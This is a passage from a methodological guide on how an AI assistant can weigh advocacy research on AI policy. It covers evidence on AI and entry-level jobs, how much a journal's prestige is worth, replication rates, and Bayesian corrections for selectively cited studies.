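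Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. They gained about 13 points relative to other occupations early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. About 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain, and the other 17 put exposed occupations below their relative level in 2018 and 2019.

Finally, the gap is much smaller in a national survey, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points there, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, and recent changes in how the Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. The data don't support a claim that the American economy as a whole has a 19 percent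 gap.

### The evidence from Denmark

The strongest challenge to an AI explanation is Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and journalists. The latest round, in late 2024, had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs, and compared people and workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

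They found no average effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Early-career employment had fallen in exposed Danish occupations, as in the United States, but it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If chatbots were replacing beginners, we would expect a larger fall at the workplaces that encouraged their use.

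But a firm might stop hiring beginners because it expects to use AI soon, or because competitors already do, and a comparison between firms would miss both effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise these problems about adoption studies in general. Their own data include a rough test by state. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most for their size, and fell least in the states that use it least. States differ in many other ways, though, so the Danish comparison of similar workplaces is more careful.

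The Danish records also end in December 2024, before companies widely used AI agents. This limits what they can show about 2026, but it doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because nearly two thirds of the American gap between the most and least exposed fifths had opened by 2024.

### Reports on the whole economy

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the study found the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average, while in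 the broader economy it barely changed.

The 1.5 million figure is a distance from a trend line, and anything that slowed white-collar hiring would increase it. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The Burning Glass Institute gives the report's subtitle as "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers," which omits that caveat. The comparison of job postings is better evidence about AI than the headline number because it separates industries by how much they use AI.

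RAISE US has a stake in the subject, though it isn't obvious which way that would push the findings. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan nonprofit with more than $500 million to spend on helping workers adapt to AI, which gives it a reason to stress the problem. But its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which might prefer milder findings.

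Many summaries cite Yale's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, for the opposing view. McKinsey Quarterly reports that the Lab finds no clear effect of AI across the economy yet, but regards the growing divergence between younger and older graduates as consistent with an effect on early careers. Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They detected no effect on employment, but real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent. The Stanford researchers found roughly the reverse, that employment diverged but base pay hardly did.

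Findings of no effect across the economy and of a large effect on young workers in exposed jobs can both be true, because an average over workers of all ages can easily hide a decline among beginners. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall among those exposed young workers comes to about 1 percent of jobs in the sample.

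### One list, two stories

Either side could fill a report from these studies without misquoting any of them.

| Source | Can support "AI is cutting entry-level jobs" | Can support "AI is not cutting jobs" |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 19 percent shortfall for exposed workers aged 22 to 25 | No widespread job losses |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Early-career employment fell in exposed Danish occupations | It fell no more where employers encouraged chatbots |
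| Burning Glass and RAISE US, in Irwin and Brown | 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs | Interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may be partly to blame |
| Yale's Budget Lab, in McKinsey Quarterly | Younger and older graduates are diverging | No clear effect across the economy |
| Edlich and Slok | Slower wage growth in exposed occupations | No detectable effect on employment |

A summary based on the middle column might read: "Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen 19 percent behind, the country is missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs, and Danish researchers have found the same decline in early careers." One based on the right-hand column might read: "Payroll records for millions of Americans show no widespread job losses from AI, Danish researchers have ruled out effects above 2 percent on pay or hours, and Yale's Budget Lab sees no clear effect on the economy."

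The two summaries share most of their sources, so an assistant that compared only the reference lists would find little missing. The summaries instead omit findings from the studies they cite. Even the title of the Stanford team's own summary can be quoted selectively, since it begins with *No Widespread Displacement* and ends with the 19 percent gap. In the sixth step, the assistant therefore has to compare findings as well as titles.

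The probability calculation doesn't work here either. It needs studies that answer the same question, and the Stanford study would count as "harm" for young workers and "no harm" for the workforce as a whole.

A fairer summary would read, "US payroll data show a growing shortfall of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them. The data don't show a broad loss of jobs. Researchers disagree about how much of the shortfall AI has caused. A Danish study with data to 2024 found a similar decline, but no sign that it was larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use."

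### Old versions of the same study

An advocate can also choose between versions of a paper. The Stanford team reported a relative decline of 13 percent in its first version, in 2025, and reports 19 percent in the current one. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 13 percent came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, and the 19 percent is a simpler comparison. By the simpler measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has grown by four points rather than six.

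Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen became more cautious as their estimate grew. In their 2025 abstract, they called the results "robust to alternative explanations" and consistent with a "significant and disproportionate impact" of AI on entry-level workers. Their 2026 abstract lists weaknesses concerning education, earlier trends and the national survey. An advocate who put the new figure beside the old wording would be making a stronger claim than the researchers made in either version.

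The Danish study changed in the opposite direction. "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) ruled out effects larger than 1 percent. The 2026 version rules out only effects larger than 2 percent, and its new title emphasizes how much work is changing even though the averages are stable. It reports, for instance, that chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and that the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. An opponent of regulation who still cites the 1 percent figure is using a tighter limit than the researchers now report.

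### Models tend to choose the same papers

After a thorough search, an assistant still has to decide which studies to mention. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (August 2026), Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues tested how language models make that choice. They collected 120 real papers about knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. For each of 120 writing tasks, they drew 30 papers at random and let the model cite at most ten. The models saw the real titles and abstracts, but with invented authors, shuffled dates and no journal names or citation counts, so they couldn't simply pick famous work.

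The researchers compared each model with random choice from the same 30 papers, much as in the calculation for the chatbot report. Under random choice, the 12 most-cited papers would have received 15.6 percent of the citations. Across 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, they received between 23.3 and 30.2 percent. There were also between two and 20 papers that each model never cited, although it was shown each of them about 30 times. Under random choice, a paper shown 30 times would go uncited about once in 190,000 tries.

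The 11 models largely favoured the same papers. A single common pattern accounted for 68 to 73 percent of the variation in their preferences, and models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company. Even the best mixture of the models kept 55 percent of the excess concentration. So an aide who checks one company's assistant against another's gets a much less independent second opinion than it seems.

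Models may share a preference for certain papers because those papers are more useful, which would be good judgement. To check, Alemohammad and colleagues gave 53 of the tasks to eight experts, whose combined choices looked like random selection. But one expert did 41 of the 53, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. The study also covers a single technical subject without political sides, so although it shows that models converge on certain papers, it leaves open whether they would favour one side of a policy dispute.

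The limit of ten citations mattered a great deal. In trial runs without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were indistinguishable from random ones. This suggests that an assistant should list every relevant study it found before picking the few to discuss, and that a user who asks for "the five key studies" should also ask for the full list.

### Models cite less critically than scholars

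Models also differ from scholars in what they write about the papers they cite. For *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the VeriCite team) removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing. Six models each had to fill the gaps, citing real references. They saw the sentences on either side, the section heading, some details of the paper and the number of works to cite. Another model then labelled every human and machine-written sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

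In the human sentences, 19 percent of citations were contrasting, which covers disagreement, conflicting findings and rival methods, compared with 11 to 17 percent for the models. When the human sentence was contrasting, models wrote a supporting one 12.5 to 31.1 percent of the time, but they made the opposite change only 3.6 to 7.6 percent of the time.

The models often couldn't tell from the surrounding sentences that the writer was about to object to something. That would explain many individual mismatches, but it doesn't as easily explain why the errors lean towards praise. Scholars aren't a neutral standard either, because someone presenting a new method has a reason to point out the faults of older ones. A less critical citation is therefore not always less accurate.

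The labels are also open to some doubt. Liu and colleagues report moderate agreement between the labelling model and three human annotators (a score of 0.60, where 1 is perfect), yet they write in their limitations section that they did not validate the labels against human judgement. A second labelling model labelled even fewer citations in the models' writing as contrasting, so the overall direction is more believable than the exact percentages.

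The six models also chose older papers than the humans did, especially for contrasting citations, where the gap was 1.6 to 3.3 years. In the jobs dispute, an assistant with this tendency could easily cite the 2025 versions of the Stanford and Danish studies and miss both revisions.

One of the models, GPT-5.1, kept essentially the same tone when given live web search, so an assistant that can search may still need an explicit instruction to look for criticism. For each study it plans to rely on, it could search separately for replies, failed replications and newer versions. It should do this just as readily when the study agrees with what it has already drafted.

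## Deciding what the name of a journal or university is worth

Suppose a campaign group writes that "a study in Nature" found chatbots harmful to teenagers, and an industry association answers with "research from Stanford." An assistant that has followed the earlier steps has already checked how many teenagers took part in each study, how the researchers chose them and what they measured. It now has to decide how much the names Nature and Stanford should add to the weight it gives each study.

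In terms of probability, the assistant is comparing two quantities, where the bar means "given":

P(finding holds | design, sample, data) and P(finding holds | design, sample, data, journal)

If similar studies are equally reliable in famous and obscure journals, the journal's name adds nothing for someone who has read the study, even if famous journals publish better research on average. Suppose famous journals' studies were more reliable only because they had larger samples. A reader who knew only the journals' names would be right to prefer the study in the famous one, but could ignore the names after seeing both sample sizes.

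Prestige is therefore mostly a substitute for information that a reader lacks. Scientists use it this way too. *A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility* describes earlier research finding that researchers who read outside their own field tend to fall back on measures such as the impact factor, which is based loosely on how often other papers cite a journal's articles. A legislative aide is nearly always reading outside their field, but an AI assistant that can open the paper needs this shortcut less.

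### Are famous journals more reliable?

*Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* (Brembs, 2018) reviewed studies that compared the quality of published research with the rank of its journal, usually measured by impact factor.

| What researchers checked | Sample | Result in higher-ranked journals |
|---|---|---|
| Computer models of molecules | Structures from many journals | Lower quality |
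| Links between genes and psychiatric traits | 81 studies | Larger overestimates, smaller samples |
| Statistical power in neuroscience | 650 studies | No difference |
| Random assignment in animal experiments | 2,671 publications | Reported less often |
| Blind assessment in the same experiments | 2,671 publications | No difference |
| Errors that changed a result's significance | 18 psychology and neuroscience journals | More errors |
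| Criteria for evidence-based medicine | Four studies | More criteria met in two, no consistent link in two |
| Duplicated images | One study | Fewer duplicates |

On Brembs's most cautious reading, reliability does not depend on where a paper appears. An assistant can also look up much of what the table covers, such as sample size and random assignment, in the paper.

The review's selection of studies may be one-sided, because Brembs doesn't describe a search for them and wants to abolish the career rewards for publishing in these journals. Brembs also writes that "not a single study" shows that higher-ranking journals publish the soundest experiments, but the last two rows include three studies that suggest they do on at least one measure.

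Larger studies since then have found much the same. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, analysed 45,144 articles from the behavioural and brain sciences and 190 attempts to replicate a result by testing it again with new data. Impact factors and citation counts were weak and inconsistent predictors of quality. Times Higher Education made a stronger claim, reporting that high-impact journals were linked to lower-quality work.

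There is less evidence about universities. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study of 14,126 psychology papers that found no link between a university's prestige and replication. But the study used a machine learning model to predict from each paper's text whether it would replicate, rather than repeating the experiments. Such predictions have a mixed record.

### Half of the findings replicate

The largest recent replication project gives a rough idea of what publication in a well-known journal is worth. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replications produced a statistically significant result in the original direction for 49.3 percent of the papers. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original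 studies to 0.10 in the replications.

This doesn't prove that prestigious journals are worse than others, because the project did not include less prominent ones. One failed replication also doesn't refute a finding. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalyzed the project's data and concluded that an original study and a single replication often don't contain enough information to settle whether a finding holds. Still, a reader who treats a finding as established because a leading journal published it is far too confident.

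Whether the researchers shared their data and code is often more useful to know. In the same programme, other teams repeated the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that they got exactly the published result for 77 percent of papers that had shared both data and code, compared with 11 percent where a team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Outsiders can therefore rarely confirm the results of papers that don't share their data. This doesn't mean those results are usually wrong, because part of the gap reflects the difficulty of rebuilding a dataset.

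Even recent articles in leading journals can be hard to check. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, describe 67 reports on 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Teams that started from the final dataset could fully reproduce 58.2 percent, but only 28.4 percent when they started from the raw data. (They give these as percentages of articles, but the figures fit 39 and 19 of the 67 reports.)

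An assistant shouldn't judge a finding by its own hunch about whether it will replicate instead of by the journal's name. The Center for Open Science reports that groups of people predicted replication correctly 76 to 78 percent of the time, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective. Newer systems are improving. In the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a public competition that began in 2025, entries were scored on their chance of ranking a replicable claim above a non-replicable one, which would be 50 percent with random guessing. The median entry's score rose from 53 percent in the first round to 66 percent in the second.

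### "A widely cited study"

Advocates also use citation counts as a sign of quality. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared 80 papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals that other researchers had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The paper describes the replicable ones as "cited 153 times less," which a careless summarizer could easily report as a ratio.

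Serra-Garcia and Gneezy could not test this, but they suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. Experts who bet on which papers would replicate predicted the failures fairly well, so reviewers could probably have seen the weakness too.

The pattern may not hold in every field. In an illustrative analysis of cancer biology, *Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses* found that fully replicated studies had more citations in policy documents and patents than the others. A high citation count shows that people have noticed a paper, but an assistant has to read some of the citing papers to learn what those people thought of it.

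### What a name is still good for

The studies above mostly compare one reviewed journal with another, so they can't show how much worse the papers would have been without peer review. Reviewers do catch mistakes and ask for missing analyses, and some journals check images or require authors to share data. According to the Center for Open Science, journals in the social sciences have tightened such rules since 2018, and some now check that the code reproduces the results. If a journal's staff have rerun the analysis, the assistant has good reason to trust the numbers more, and it should mention that check instead of the journal's name.

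A reader without expertise also needs some cue to a source's quality. An aide with five minutes and no training in statistics will do better to trust a peer-reviewed article than a random web page. Even an AI assistant sometimes has only the abstract. It can then reasonably give some weight to peer review, since the reviewers read the full paper, but it should tell the user that it has seen only the abstract.

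The evidence on prestige comes mainly from psychology, economics and biomedicine. AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences or as preprints, so journal rank may work differently in their field.

### Kinds of publication that share a name

An advocate can use a journal's reputation to support a claim that its reviewers never checked. A research article reports methods and results, and outside researchers have normally reviewed it. An editorial or comment in the same journal gives an opinion, often without outside review. When an editorial or comment cites research, the assistant should trace that research to its source, as it would for any other advocacy writing.

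Publishers also run several journals under similar names. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's paper appeared in Science Advances, a less selective journal from the publisher of Science. Calling it "a study in Science" would be wrong, but the mistake wouldn't make the paper any weaker.

A working paper from a famous university may have had no review. For example, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used a language model to check the data and code behind 4,452 articles in five economics journals, and the model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them. The three researchers are affiliated with Harvard and MIT, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued the paper. Its first page states that NBER working papers have not been peer-reviewed. The universities' names show where the researchers work, but not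 that anyone there approved the findings. Journalists made this less clear when they called the NANDA project's report on AI pilots an "MIT report."

Large projects can mix several kinds of publication. The replication programme published three papers in Nature and released others as preprints on the same day. The findings on how well people and machines predict replication are in the preprints, so writing that "research in Nature shows that AI can't predict which studies will hold up" would wrongly imply that Nature published them.

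An assistant shouldn't dismiss preprints, which make up about two fifths of the research citations in comments to US regulators on AI. It should also describe both sides' sources in the same way. If both sides cite working papers and the assistant calls one "an unreviewed preprint" and the other "a Stanford study," it favours the second, even though both descriptions are true.

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

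In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint called "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation." It described a large US company that had given an AI tool to its 1,018 materials scientists, team by team, in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44 percent more materials.

This was close to ideal evidence for anyone who wanted to argue that AI speeds up science, because it reported a large effect from a randomized experiment in a real workplace. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that two of MIT's leading economists praised it and that The Economist and The Wall Street Journal cited it. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, referred to it in a report dated March 27, 2025, and the European Central Bank did so on April 1.

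By then MIT had already begun a confidential review of the paper. The review started in early February, after the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, took their concerns about the research to the university. On May 16 MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data." Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. MIT also contacted The Quarterly Journal of Economics, to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper.

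MIT mentioned "misconduct" but did not disclose the review's outcome because of student privacy laws. An assistant should therefore report that MIT has disowned the paper and its data, but should not speculate about what Toner-Rodgers did.

Readers who ignored names and studied the methods could still have been misled in this case, because the methods as described were excellent. Outsiders couldn't examine the data, and neither MIT's name nor praise from famous economists made up for that. Peer review might not have caught the problem either.

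Before relying on a paper, an assistant should check whether anyone has retracted, withdrawn or corrected it. The paper's own page may not show this. MIT asked the preprint server arXiv to mark this paper as withdrawn, but understood that only an author could submit such a request, and Toner-Rodgers had not done so. A web search for the title with words such as "withdrawn" or "retracted" would have found MIT's statement. An assistant that answers from memory is at particular risk of missing such a statement, because its training data may contain more of the early praise than of the later disavowal.

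Later papers often don't mention a study's problems. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12 percent of the citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure. A status check also can't reveal a problem that nobody has made public. The Congressional Research Service and the European Central Bank cited the paper more than six weeks before MIT's announcement, which excuses them but not anyone who cites the 44 percent as a finding now.

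Most corrections are much less dramatic. The first version of Brembs's review said that rejection rates at the most prestigious journals had fallen below 10 percent. The *Corrigendum* (2018) changed "rejection" to "acceptance", which reversed the meaning of the sentence but did not change the review's conclusions. An assistant that quoted the uncorrected sentence would tell its user that these journals accept more than 90 percent of submissions.

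### How models respond to names

Two years ago, models seemed to pay little attention to signs of authority. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 pairs of web passages that disagreed on a question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Adding scientific references to a passage hardly made the models more likely to side with it, while adding a line that said the text was about the question helped a great deal. But those models are now old, and they didn't see the web addresses, so the experiment mostly tested the style of the text rather than the name of its source.

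Names had a large effect in three experiments from June 2026. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four small models to score applicants for jobs, scholarships, loans and grants from 0 to 10. In the third experiment the applicants differed only in their name, their university (MIT or the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador) and where they had published (Nature or an obscure open-access journal). The average scores were:

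| | Nature | Obscure journal |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.97 | 6.23 |
| University of Guayaquil | 7.82 | 5.69 |

Publishing in Nature raised the score by 1.94 points on average, and coming from MIT raised it by 0.34, so the journal's effect was 5.7 times as large. The journal effect ranged from 0.88 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 2.94 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The models were scoring people rather than evidence, and an employer might reasonably count a Nature paper as an achievement. The obscure journal, Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning, was also an extreme choice. Leyva-Vázquez edits it, and the models may have been reacting to its unusual subject as well as its low rank. The 5.7 therefore doesn't show how much a current assistant would overvalue a Nature paper in a policy summary. An earlier audit that Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache cite comes closer to that question. It found that models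 reviewing manuscripts penalized those from less prestigious institutions.

In January 2026, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested what models do when two sources contradict each other. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. They then measured how far naming the sources shifted the model's answer:

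preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

Overall, the 13 models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations. Academic titles made only a small difference. The experiment didn't include journals or universities. All 13 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and came from families that are no longer current.

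The models had only the source to judge by, so preferring official records to a stranger's post was sensible. More worryingly, repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference. In a policy dispute, a trade association and six of its members might all submit the same estimate. An assistant should trace the seven copies to their origin and count them as one piece of evidence.

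Neither of these experiments can show whether attention to names makes answers more accurate, because there was no correct score for the applicants or correct version of the invented facts. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) could test this because its dataset, CONFACT, includes 611 claims that fact-checkers had already judged true or false, and for which Google returned pages on both sides. Its information about the sources came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets.

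They tried giving this information to the system at three stages. The table shows the results when the system was simply asked for an answer. The scores are F1, averaged over true and false claims, on a scale of 0 to 100. Accuracy would be misleading because a model that called every claim false would be right 80 percent of the time.

| Use of source information | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
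| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove pages from unreliable sources | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Rank passages partly by credibility | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Show the model a description of each source | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Source descriptions helped a little when the model could read them beside the passages. The paper's text gives Llama's gain in F1 as 10 points, but its table shows a gain of two points with the same prompt, or three when another model wrote descriptions for sources that the website hadn't rated. Ranking by credibility made the answers worse. Ge and colleagues point out that the most credible source may not have the most relevant evidence, and that a model may need to see a misleading page to recognize what is wrong with it.

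This result is compatible with the concern about prestige. The descriptions in CONFACT covered an outlet's record, including its accuracy and any history of misinformation, which is much more informative than fame. The model also had only short passages and could not investigate the events itself, and news outlets probably differ more in reliability than established journals do. Source information should therefore help more in checking a news story than in judging a study whose methods and data are open to inspection.

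When an assistant weighs policy research, it should consider an industry association's study even if it distrusts the association, noting who paid for the study and how accurate the association's earlier figures were. It should treat a campaign group's study the same way. To check whether a famous name has influenced its judgement, it can assess a study's methods first with the journal and university hidden, then with them visible. If the second assessment is more favourable, the assistant should be able to give a specific reason for the change, such as a data check by the journal.

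## Working out how far a selected study should change a conclusion

Suppose the campaign group in the opening example cites a study in which outside audits reduced serious failures at AI companies. The assistant has traced the study, checked its scope and found nothing wrong with it. But the group chose this study, and the assistant still has to decide how much the study should raise its estimate of the probability that audits work.

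Without selection, this takes one multiplication. Assume that a study of this kind has a 60 percent chance of finding a reduction if audits work and a 20 percent chance if they don't, since a study can miss a real effect or find one by luck. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, which here is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

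odds after the study = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the assistant started at even odds, they become 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent.

### The correction for selection

That answer is right if only one study exists, or if the group picked its study without regard to the result. Now suppose that researchers have run n independent studies and the group cites a favourable one whenever one exists. The assistant can then conclude only that at least one of the n studies was favourable.

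Let p1 be the chance of a favourable result if the claim is true, and p0 the chance if it is false. If the claim is true, each study has a chance of 1 − p1 of not being favourable, so the chance that none of them is favourable is (1 − p1)^n. The chance of at least one favourable study is therefore 1 − (1 − p1)^n. The same steps with p0 cover the case where the claim is false, so:

likelihood ratio = [1 − (1 − p1)^n] ÷ [1 − (1 − p0)^n]

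The table applies this to the ordinary study described above and to a stricter one that has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

| Studies to choose from | Ordinary study: ratio | Even odds become | Strict study: ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 75% | 16.0 | 94% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 70% | 9.8 | 91% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 60% | 4.4 | 82% |
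| 10 | 1.1 | 53% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 20 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.6 | 61% |

At least one of ten ordinary studies will almost certainly favour audits if audits work, but there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will even if they don't. The assistant therefore learns very little from seeing one favourable study. Strict studies lose less of their value when an advocate selects them, because they rarely produce a false positive to select.

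Selection also inflates the size of an effect. Suppose ten studies estimate how much audits reduce failures, the true effect is zero, and the studies' errors follow a bell curve. The largest estimate will lie on average 1.54 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 5 percentage points, that is a reduction in failures of about 8 points. An assistant shouldn't present a figure chosen this way as the likely effect.

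The assistant rarely knows n, so it can average over several possible values, as long as it averages the top and bottom of the fraction separately. If n is equally likely to be 1, 5 or 10, whether or not the claim is true, the top averages 0.86 and the bottom 0.59, for a ratio of about 1.5. Averaging the three ratios instead would give 1.9, which is too high, because the existence of a favourable study makes it more likely that the group had many to choose from. The values of p1 and p0 are also judgements, so the assistant should try several and shouldn't tell a user "59 percent" as though someone had measured it.

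The method also works for a longer list. The invented report on chatbots and teenagers cited five studies that found harm, out of 20 comparable studies of which eight found harm. Suppose these are ordinary studies and the assistant starts at even odds:

- If it takes the five at face value, the ratio is 3⁵ = 243, and the probability of harm rises to 99.6 percent.
- If it knows that 20 studies exist, and assumes that the group would show five harmful results whenever it could, the ratio is 2.7 and the probability is 73 percent.
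- If it reads all 20, each study that found harm multiplies the odds by 3 and each of the others by 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The ratio is 3⁸ × 0.5¹² = 1.6, and the probability is 62 percent.

### Why the advocate's rule matters

How far a selected study should change a conclusion depends on how the advocate chose it. Yudkowsky (2007) gives an example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* of a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

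In the coin example the listener knows the speaker's rule, but in a policy dispute the assistant has to guess it. The formula assumes that the group looked at every study and picked a favourable one. If the search for omitted studies shows that an innocent rule, such as citing only randomized trials, explains the choice, the cited studies deserve full weight.

### What silence reveals

Economists have studied the same problem from the advocate's side. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one but can't misreport it. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer.

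A salesman with the best possible data will show it. A buyer who sees nothing can therefore rule out the best data, so a salesman with the second-best data gains by showing that, and so on down to the worst. In the audit example, if everyone knew that the campaign group had five ordinary studies and it showed none of them, the likelihood ratio would be (0.4 ÷ 0.8)⁵, or 1/32. A probability of 50 percent would fall to about 3 percent.

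This result rarely applies to AI policy, because readers can't tell what an advocate has withheld. A company that publishes no test of some danger may have run ten tests and disliked the results, or it may have run none. Milgrom mentions the case where the buyer can't verify N but doesn't explore it. If companies had to list each test in a public register before running it, AI policy would be closer to Milgrom's model.

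In Milgrom's second version, which is more like a policy report, the buyer knows N but has time for only k of the items. The salesman shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that no hidden item is better than the worst one shown.

Real people are less suspicious than these buyers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen.

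In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested selection directly in an experiment with 414 students. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The sender saw the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of them. Senders earned more when receivers thought red was more likely, while receivers were paid for accuracy. Balls marked A were the strongest evidence for red, making up 45 percent of the red urn and 10 percent of the yellow one.

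When the sender could show only one ball and it was an A, the formula above gives an 82 percent chance that the urn was red if the sender had one ball to choose from, 60 percent with ten and 50 percent with fifty. Receivers guessed 82 percent on average with one ball and 64 percent with fifty, so they adjusted for selection, but not enough. Their true error with fifty balls was smaller than the 14-point gap between 64 and 50 percent, because some senders were unwilling to mislead and held back their best balls when the urn was yellow. The researchers' regression, which accounts for how senders behaved, gives a best guess of about 55 percent.

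Senders with only one ball hid it about a third of the time, but those with ten or fifty to choose from almost always showed one. Rules requiring advocates to present some evidence would therefore do little where evidence is plentiful.

Selected evidence can also be informative when even the best of it is weak. When senders picked three balls to show out of ten, their messages correlated more strongly with the urn's colour (0.82) than when they had only three balls (0.73), though the correlation fell to 0.39 when they picked from fifty. A sender with a yellow urn often can't find three good balls among ten, so a weak message is a sign that the urn is yellow. Similarly, if a well-funded association with dozens of studies to choose from leads with a poor one, that counts against its claim.

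Farina and colleagues told receivers how many balls the sender had, so the experiment shows how people reason when they know the size of the pool. An aide reading a report on AI also has to estimate the size of the pool.

### When two advocates disagree

An aide with a report from each side may still be missing relevant facts. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, a 1986 paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, concludes that competition between advocates is not generally enough to bring out such facts when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. If the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, though, competition can reduce or even remove the need for the decision-maker to be sophisticated, because one of them always has a reason to reveal each fact.

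Their model assumes that the advocates have the relevant information and can prove it. In AI policy, the company that built an AI model may be the only one with data on how it fails, so a campaign group can't supply what the company omits. The sides also aren't always opposed. Two companies that disagree about a licensing bill may both prefer not to discuss a weakness their AI models share. Yudkowsky points out that real problems often have more than two sides, so the best answer may be one that neither advocate wants to defend.

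The resources needed to produce and present evidence matter too. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure uses up resources, each advocate may reveal less because others reveal more. Under some conditions, an extra advocate leaves the reader worse off.

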